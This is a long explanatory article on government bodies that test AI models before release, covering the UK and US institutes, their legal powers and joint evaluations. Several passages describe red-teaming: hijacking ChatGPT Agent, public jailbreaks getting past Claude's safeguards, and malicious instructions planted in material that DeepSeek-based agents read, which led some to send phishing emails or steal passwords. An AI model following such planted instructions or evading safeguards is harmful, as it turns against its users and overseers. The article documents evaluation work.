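# Government bodies that test AI models before release: voluntary access, binding authority and institutional design

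## What government testing before release is, and what powers a testing body can hold

In government testing before release, or pre-deployment testing, a public body examines an AI model that the developer has not yet released to customers, looking for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The practice dates from 2023 and mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The best-known testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in autumn 2026 when "Super Intelligence" was added to its name.

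Most testing bodies have no legal power over the companies whose models they test. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, notes that the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, cannot compel a company to pause a release or impose sanctions. They work through voluntary agreements, under which a developer gives testers access to a model, hears their findings, and decides for itself when to release it. People disagree about whether governments should have stronger powers.

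### How a test runs

The developer supplies the model and decides how much of it the testers see. In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American centre, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provided versions the public never gets, with safeguards reduced or removed.

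Safeguards are meant to keep users from getting harmful answers. They include training the model to refuse, filters that block certain outputs, and monitors that flag suspicious accounts. If testers see only the safeguarded product, they cannot tell whether a model is unable to plan a cyberattack or just refuses to. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of its methods, therefore asks for both the version that will go on sale and a "helpful only" version without the training to refuse. It also asks for the ability to switch safeguards off and to train the model further. Testers need to know what a model can do without safeguards because safeguards fail. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they have tried.

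Testers examine what a malicious user could do with a model, mainly in cyberattacks and in chemical and biological weapons work. They also test how well its safeguards hold up and how far it can act on its own, including whether it has the skills to copy itself to other machines. The British institute also studies effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs. The cheapest method is to ask the model a large set of questions and have another AI model grade the answers against experts' marking schemes. To test cyber skills, testers often give the model software tools and a target computer system, and see whether it can find a "flag" hidden there. Specialists may also spend days probing a model by hand. In an uplift study, people attempt a task with the model's help, and testers compare their results with those of people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

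Testing bodies continue to examine models after release, and some of their most informative results come then. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) is a recent example. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the British institute built as its hardest cyber test. The two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled and nobody was defending the network, so the result measures their ability and gives little indication of what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The institute published the result on December 1, about three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale.

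Time is short before a launch. In 2024 the British institute was piloting three tiers of testing, with worrying results in one tier setting off the next:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Tests with some manual work, including attempts to draw out hidden abilities, take another one to two weeks.
- Full expert probing, sometimes with an uplift study, can take several weeks.

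Testing could take a month or more if the model's results alarmed the testers at each stage. To save time, the institute designs its tests and drafts the format of its report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model, though it is still unclear how similar the proxy must be. Even a thorough test gives something like a lower bound on what a model can do. The institute conceded that it was far from being able to claim that its tests showed the most a determined user might get from a model.

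The developer mostly gets back a list of faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such exchanges. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its team combined two new security flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the systems the agent had access to in that session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI spent the summer attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, with roughly weekly meetings, and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI chose these examples, and both are success stories, but they show that a company might want such a test because expert attackers report what they find to it first.

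The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and developers do not receive a certificate after testing.

### The ladder of powers

A government that wants more than voluntary cooperation can add legal powers. The table orders these powers by how much control each takes from the developer, with recall last because it applies after release. Some examples come from drug and car regulation, where such powers are older.

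| Power | What the law compels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access by agreement | Nothing; the developer may withdraw | CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Duty to report | Handing over information, such as the company's own test results | US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, for developers of the largest models |
| Compelled access | Letting a public body examine the model | The EU AI Office's power to evaluate general-purpose models |
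| Compelled testing | A test, by the developer or by someone else | The EU AI Act's duty on developers of the most capable models to evaluate them |
| Compelled delay | Waiting for a set period | The 30 days a US drug company ordinarily waits between filing its plans and starting a first human trial |
| Prior approval | Holding the product back until a public body says yes | A new drug in the United States |
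| Recall after release | Withdrawing or repairing a product already in use | Defective cars in the United States |

Under voluntary access, the weakest arrangement, testing depends on the developer's goodwill. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, points out that UK AISI cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release, and that companies can stop cooperating at any time. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, which had not happened before with a major model, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

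Some of these powers look alike but work differently. Compelled access lets a public body examine a model if it chooses to, while compelled testing requires someone to test the model, though that may be the company itself. The powers to delay and to approve a release differ in what happens when the public body doesn't respond. The company may go ahead once a waiting period ends, so a slow or understaffed office delays it by a known number of days. Under prior approval, the company must wait for a decision, so the same office can hold up a product indefinitely.

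A government does not have to adopt these powers in order. American carmakers, for example, certify their own cars and sell them without prior approval, yet face compulsory recalls. That arrangement would better suit AI models that run only on a company's own servers, because the company can switch them off. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can recall the copies. However, a testing body can examine published weights without the company's agreement. The American centre has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

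A regulator with the power to approve releases could also set conditions for them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new institutions, describes a gradual process in which companies first share their own test results, then independent bodies run the tests, and "in time" a regulator decides whether to authorise release. If the results fell short, the regulator could demand further tests, stronger safeguards or more training of the model. To make any of these demands, it would need a standard for "acceptably safe", which a body that only reports faults does not need.

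### Choices besides legal power

Two bodies on the same rung can still behave very differently, depending on five other choices.

Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides what to do about a test's findings. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that an internal advisory group made a recommendation and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. Even an excellent test can change nothing if nobody has settled beforehand who will decide what to do about the findings. France's national institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision their work will inform, who will make it, and what results would change it.

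A testing body must also decide how much to publish. techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported early on that the UK institute would publish only selected results and keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A developer that can see the test questions can train for them. Raconteur, a business magazine, later counted two detailed published evaluations, compared with 22 models that the institute had tested but not named. The institute has published more since, including Zero Energy. Sometimes the public learns of a government test from the developer, as when Anthropic reported the institute's cyber results in its document on Claude Opus 5. Taylor (2026), who established the American centre at NIST, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* for public, standardised safety benchmarks. Canada's institute has proposed a compromise in which evaluators publish their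 aims and methods but withhold dangerous data and the details of successful attacks.

The third choice is who appoints the head and who can dismiss them. A minister who can remove the head at will can discourage an unwelcome finding without giving an order. A fixed term offers some protection. Ministers also influence the body's work. When CAISI announced its new agreements in May 2026, NIST said the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce.

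A testing body funded by a government grant depends on the next budget. Fees from the companies it tests are steadier, but they raise the worry that the regulator will come to see those companies as its customers. American drug companies pay such fees towards the review of their own products. AI developers also contribute work. OpenAI did custom engineering to give UK AISI deep access to its systems, but a developer under no obligation can decline to do this.

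The last element is the trigger, the event that starts a test. The British institute began with models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. It admitted that this could miss risky systems. Launch alone is a poor trigger because a model's abilities can grow afterwards, when the developer connects it to new tools or outsiders find better ways to use it. The institute's 2024 account therefore suggests repeating tests after major updates and testing during training, when a model first overtakes its predecessors.

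### Standards body, regulator or intelligence agency

A testing body's powers depend largely on where it sits in government. A standards body develops and publishes measurement methods that others may adopt. NIST is a standards body and has no power to punish companies. A regulator applies rules to companies and can penalise those that break them; the EU AI Office has this role for general-purpose models. Intelligence agencies collect secrets about adversaries and publish little.

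A government can house its model testers in a standards body, a regulator or an intelligence service, and each has an advantage the others lack. Companies can show a standards body their weaknesses without handing evidence to an enforcer, which probably helps to explain how much access the voluntary institutes have had. A regulator can require access when a company is unwilling to give it. Intelligence services know how hostile states' hackers work, which testers need to know to judge whether a model would help those hackers. But if the testers worked in an intelligence service, the public would see less of the results, and an agency that breaks into computers may have its own uses for the flaws it finds.

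In practice the institutes draw on expertise from elsewhere in government. UK AISI, which is part of the science ministry, built its recent cyber tests in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, an arm of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. An institute can also take on its host department's other duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security under voluntary agreements. It is also to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same office therefore looks for faults in the industry's products and defends that industry's interests abroad.

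### The international network

Public institutes multiplied after the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya now have them, and together with Britain, the United States and the European Union they form a network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its work now focuses on method. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul that summer and completed their first joint guidance,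 which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, written a few months earlier, had called the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal", citing American withdrawal from joint testing. The guidance only modestly counters that criticism. The network cannot compel developers to act, and most of its members cannot do so at home either. The clear exception is the European Union, whose AI Office can compel access to a model to evaluate it.

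## The US AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025: voluntary testing beside a duty to report

From October 2023, a US executive order legally required developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. A new body, the US AI Safety Institute (USAISI), also tested models, but only when the developers agreed. A new president revoked the reporting duty less than fifteen months after it began, but the voluntary testing continued.

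### What developers had to report

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. The order covers subjects from workers' rights to privacy, and the reporting duty takes up part of one subsection. That subsection gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring information from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one.

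The order defined such a model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is useful in many settings, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

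A company can hardly know before training whether a model will fit that description. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the order therefore used computing power as the test:

- For most models, the duty applied above 10²⁶ operations of training, an operation being a single arithmetic step.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it applied above 10²³ operations.
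- For computing clusters, it applied to machines in one data centre, linked at over 100 gigabits per second, that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

A cluster at the third threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about 12 days to train a model at the first threshold.

Developers had to describe their current and planned training, say who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training from attack and guarded the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done about the findings. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whether or not they developed models.

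NIST was to write guidance on how to run red-team tests, and companies would then report the results of tests based on it. Until then, they had to submit the results of "any red-team testing" they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to submit. The subsection gave officials no power to examine a model themselves or delay its release.

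Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. The act allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Critics such as the Mercatus Center argued that parts of the order went beyond what the act allows.

### From one survey to quarterly reports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is better known for export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports. It sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. In September it published a proposal in the Federal Register to make the reporting regular, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

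Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting. Acquiring a large cluster would trigger the same process, though the bureau raised the connection speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters.

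The burden would have been small: in the Federal Register notice, the bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It also acknowledged that the order's threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The duty therefore mainly covered models that companies were planning or training, and gave the government little information about those already in use.

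The bureau defended the proposal almost entirely on grounds of military supply. It said makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software were starting to build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and well protected, and what an adversary could do with them. This was probably the natural way to justify a rule under a law about defence production, but it meant the reports would serve industrial planning as much as public safety. The public would not have seen the reports, because the act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence.

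The bureau accepted comments until October 11, 2024. The order that the proposal was meant to carry out was revoked about three months later. No final rule appears to have followed, and it is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the proposal.

### An institute that tested by agreement

The order also gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development, start an effort to create benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and draft the red-team guidance that companies' reports would depend on. The subsection that assigns this work does not mention a safety institute. USAISI was created after the order as a new unit inside NIST to develop tests and guidelines.

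The Commerce Department thus ran both the mandatory reporting and the voluntary testing, but through different offices. The export-control bureau could demand documents but had no duty to test anything. The testers worked at the institute, which needed a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

It obtained that permission from Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals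 With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

NIST's announcement does not mention any duty to publish results, or any requirement that a company wait for them before launching a model. It also does not specify how many days of access the testers would get, which models counted as "major", or what would happen if the institute found something alarming. The memoranda may have covered some of these points.

The voluntary arrangement could cover models that the legal duty did not. The announcement sets no computing threshold, so the institute could test an important new model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The institute could also form its own view of a model, whereas the export-control bureau would have had only the company's account.

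### The joint tests of late 2024

That autumn, USAISI and UK AISI together tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of access and shared initial findings with the developer before launch. The results became public four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's.

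The testers first ran the model on a practice set of tasks, read what it had done, and fixed any problems in the set-up that were limiting its performance. Then they ran the full tests. In many of these, the model worked as an agent. The testers ran each command it proposed in a sealed-off computer environment and returned the output so it could choose its next step. They also ran earlier models from both companies on the same tasks for comparison.

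The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and the scores on the easier British cyber tasks from the institutes' technical reports. The figure in brackets is the best score among the comparison models.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
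| UK: hacking tasks for a technical non-expert | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK: hacking tasks for a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The hacking scores count a task as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts. Many of the gaps are smaller than they look. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Claude on 14 apprentice-level tasks, so a lead of 36% to 29% is a difference of one task. Claude also trailed by just one task out of 40 on the American challenges. The scores were not very stable either. When the British testers compared the upgraded Claude with o1 a few weeks later, Claude scored 46% on 13 apprentice-level tasks.

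The clearest difference was on the American challenges, where o1 solved everything that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of the others could. These challenges came from public competitions, which record how long the first human team took, so the testers had a rough measure of difficulty. According to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), no model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes, and the hardest had taken nearly 25 hours. Such scores are now only of historical interest, given the Zero Energy result of 2026.

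Only the American institute published results on biology. It gave Claude 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, such as how to fix a faulty procedure or interpret a DNA sequence. Claude did worse than human experts on most types of question, but when given software for analysing sequences, it did slightly better than them on questions about DNA and proteins. A test without tools would not have shown this, and real users often have similar tools. The questions did not cover knowledge of biological weapons, and the institute's testers suggested that laboratory uplift studies would be a better guide to the real risk.

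The testers also attacked Claude's safeguards, which they did not do with o1. The American institute used publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The British institute added jailbreaks of its own and found that it could "routinely" get past the safeguards. These findings did not stop Claude's release. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had shown the same weakness in earlier studies, and that a developer may have defences they did not test.

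For the o1 exercise, OpenAI supplied an early version that often made mistakes in using tools and formatting its output, and that lacked some of the protections planned for the public version. Testers had to adjust their prompts and build in ways for the model to recover from errors. They warned that a better-tuned version might score higher, and the British testers concluded that they could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American testers by reviewing records of the model's hacking attempts, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

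In both technical reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a few subject areas for a short time and spent much less than it would cost to pay a person to do the same tasks. The exercise did show that two governments could test a commercial model before launch and give the developer their findings in time to act on them. The published reports do not show whether either company changed anything as a result.

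### The revocation of January 2025

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service records that he did so through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of his predecessor's orders. Trump called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome, the trade publication CIO Dive reported.

The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports, but it did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under the old order, so Trump signed a second order three days later (Federal Register, 2025). It directed White House officials to review all of those actions and identify any that stood in the way of the new official aim, "America's global AI dominance". Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, and to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime.

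USAISI continued under a new name from June 2025. Its agreements with the companies stayed in place, since they had never depended on the reporting duty. OpenAI later described its work with the renamed centre as a continuing voluntary collaboration. The Defense Production Act remained law, so another president could try to use it to demand reports again.

Trump could do all of this without Congress because Congress had not created any of it. Its members had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and none gave an agency broad power to regulate the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows a president to collect information "in his discretion" but does not require it, so Trump could lawfully choose not to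 use that power.

The institute was similarly exposed, because no statute fixed its name or tasks and the commerce secretary could change both. If Congress had written the reporting duty into law, a hostile president might still have enforced it weakly, but repealing it would have taken another act of Congress. But Biden's order had companies answering a mandatory survey within three months, when Congress had passed no comparable law.

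## The renamed US centre since June 2025: wider agreements and unchanged powers

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that USAISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new list of tasks. Within a year, three more large developers had agreed to let the centre test their models, but it never gained the power to require a test. In 2026 the centre lost two directors in three months, was told to stop publishing its findings, and came under closer White House control.

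### From safety to security and competition

USAISI's job had been to understand the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Lutnick described a different job in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He then said the centre would keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick presumably meant that the centre would keep looking for national security threats but take less interest in wider social harms.

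The list of tasks in the statement fits that reading. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. USAISI had already tested for cyber and biological risks, so the language changed more than the work did in this area. The examples leave out models that evade human control, a danger listed in Biden's order, but the centre may still test for it, since they are only examples.

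Most of the new tasks concern foreign AI. The centre is to compare American systems with those of "adversaries", track how widely people adopt foreign models, and assess the state of international competition. It is also to search adversaries' models for security flaws and foreign influence, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

Lutnick also made the centre the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing AI. A developer could arrange tests through one office, which would coordinate with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and others. This is convenient for companies, and it gives the centre a reason to keep them happy. In the same statement, Lutnick gave the centre its task of resisting foreign regulation.

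The centre's legal position stayed the same. It remained part of NIST, with instructions to write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, and test models under voluntary agreements. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed this continuity. Its spokesman MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's "core mission" would continue under a new name. The centre did keep the same powers and much of the same testing, but it was also asked to measure America's lead over China, and USAISI had no comparable brief.

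### Five developers under agreement

On May 5, 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said those partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. The renegotiated terms reflect Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, but NIST did not say in its announcement what had changed.

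Like the 2024 memoranda, the agreements cover related research as well as testing before and after release. With more than 40 evaluations completed by then, testing had become routine, but what it achieved is less clear. NIST did not name the models or say how many tests came before release. It said only that the agreements supported "voluntary product improvements".

Evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that the centre convenes. The provision for classified testing could matter for weapons research, where a realistic test may contain government secrets. However, Lutnick had asked the centre in his statement to lead only unclassified evaluations, so another agency may lead the classified ones.

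The centre also took on more work to protect companies' products. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* attributes this to the Action Plan, under which Trump told the centre to help protect the private sector from AI security risks. Before July 2025, OpenAI had mainly worked with the centre to measure what its models could do in areas such as hacking and chemistry. The attack on ChatGPT Agent that month was instead meant to find out how an outsider could take over the product. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's agreements with the American and British bodies as a way to strengthen safeguards and make evaluations more reliable.

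### How the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro

The centre can publish more freely about open-weight models, which it can test without an agreement. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) explains how the centre reached that figure.

The testers ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check their setup, they first reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They then used nine benchmarks in five fields. They had committed to their overall set of benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

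Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained their models on the answers. The centre built one of them, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. For cybersecurity, the testers used 285 difficult hacking challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University.

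| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
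| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five fields | Estimated ability, in points | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and fell well behind it on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. To turn such a mixed record into one number, the centre adapted item response theory, a method from exam scoring. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

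p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of solving it. The researchers estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed successes and failures. In this simple version of the method, solving a hard task counts no more than solving an easy one of equal weight. A benchmark on which every model scores near the maximum does little to separate them, because their scores hardly differ.

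The centre scores models on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving any given task. If DeepSeek V4, at 800 points, has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would have about a 75% chance and GPT-5.5 about 93%. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The gap was much smaller in DeepSeek's own figures, which showed V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both only about two months old. Most of the discrepancy seems to come from the choice of tests, since V4 did well on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported and worse on several that it had not. Companies naturally advertise their best results, which is a good argument for having a public body run its own tests.

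The eight-month figure is less precise than it looks, though. The centre weighted the five fields equally but used only one benchmark each for cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. V4 did badly on both, and those two tests probably had a large influence on the result. The testers also ran V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and used the statistical model to estimate its full score. Small differences in how a test is run can also affect scores. The centre noted that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and computing budgets.

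The centre also compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek charged more for most text that users send to the model but less for text that the model writes, so the testers calculated what each model cost on tasks that both solved. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's.

That finding is some evidence that the centre's researchers could publish results their superiors might not like, because Lutnick had been eager to make political use of the centre's first DeepSeek evaluation, published on September 30, 2025. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, he declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the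 American models better and cheaper, but seven months later the centre reported that DeepSeek had the advantage on price.

The first evaluation covered security in more detail. The testers planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while doing a user's task. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using leading American models, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluation of V4 reports no such tests. It mainly compares ability and price, and it began after the model was already available for anyone to download.

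### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. Burns started on Monday, April 20, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's unnamed sources said officials were concerned about his work at Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, says the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

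*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts disagree about who made the decision, but in both a director lost the job within days, before anyone could have judged his work. If the Post is right about the reason, the centre has a recruitment problem, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them.

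Chris Fall took over the same month. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later spent three years at MITRE, a research organisation, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 20 that he had resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. When the department announced it in April, its spokesman had called Fall the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, and Mitchell's report of that statement mentions no time limit.

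Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier and kept that job too. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November 8, when the Associated Press reported on the centre's condition in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News.

### The halt to public reports

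On June 9, 2026, between the two departures, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on the models it reviewed. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director. The pause was to last while agencies carried out an executive order on AI that Trump had signed a week earlier. The centre would continue testing models and sharing results within the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which relied on unnamed sources.

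The Journal linked the instruction to growing fears that people could use advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The case for secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker choose a model. But the centre could have left out the dangerous details and published the rest, as Canada's institute recommends. Rivalry between agencies may also have contributed. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the executive order was giving a new group work that the centre was already doing.

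Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In the letter, which his office published as *CAISI Letter* (2026), he asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a role in testing and wanted it to work with the centre. He argued mainly that publication serves American interests. The centre's reports had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones, warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and helped private researchers improve their own tests. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, so Budd raised the matter about two months earlier.

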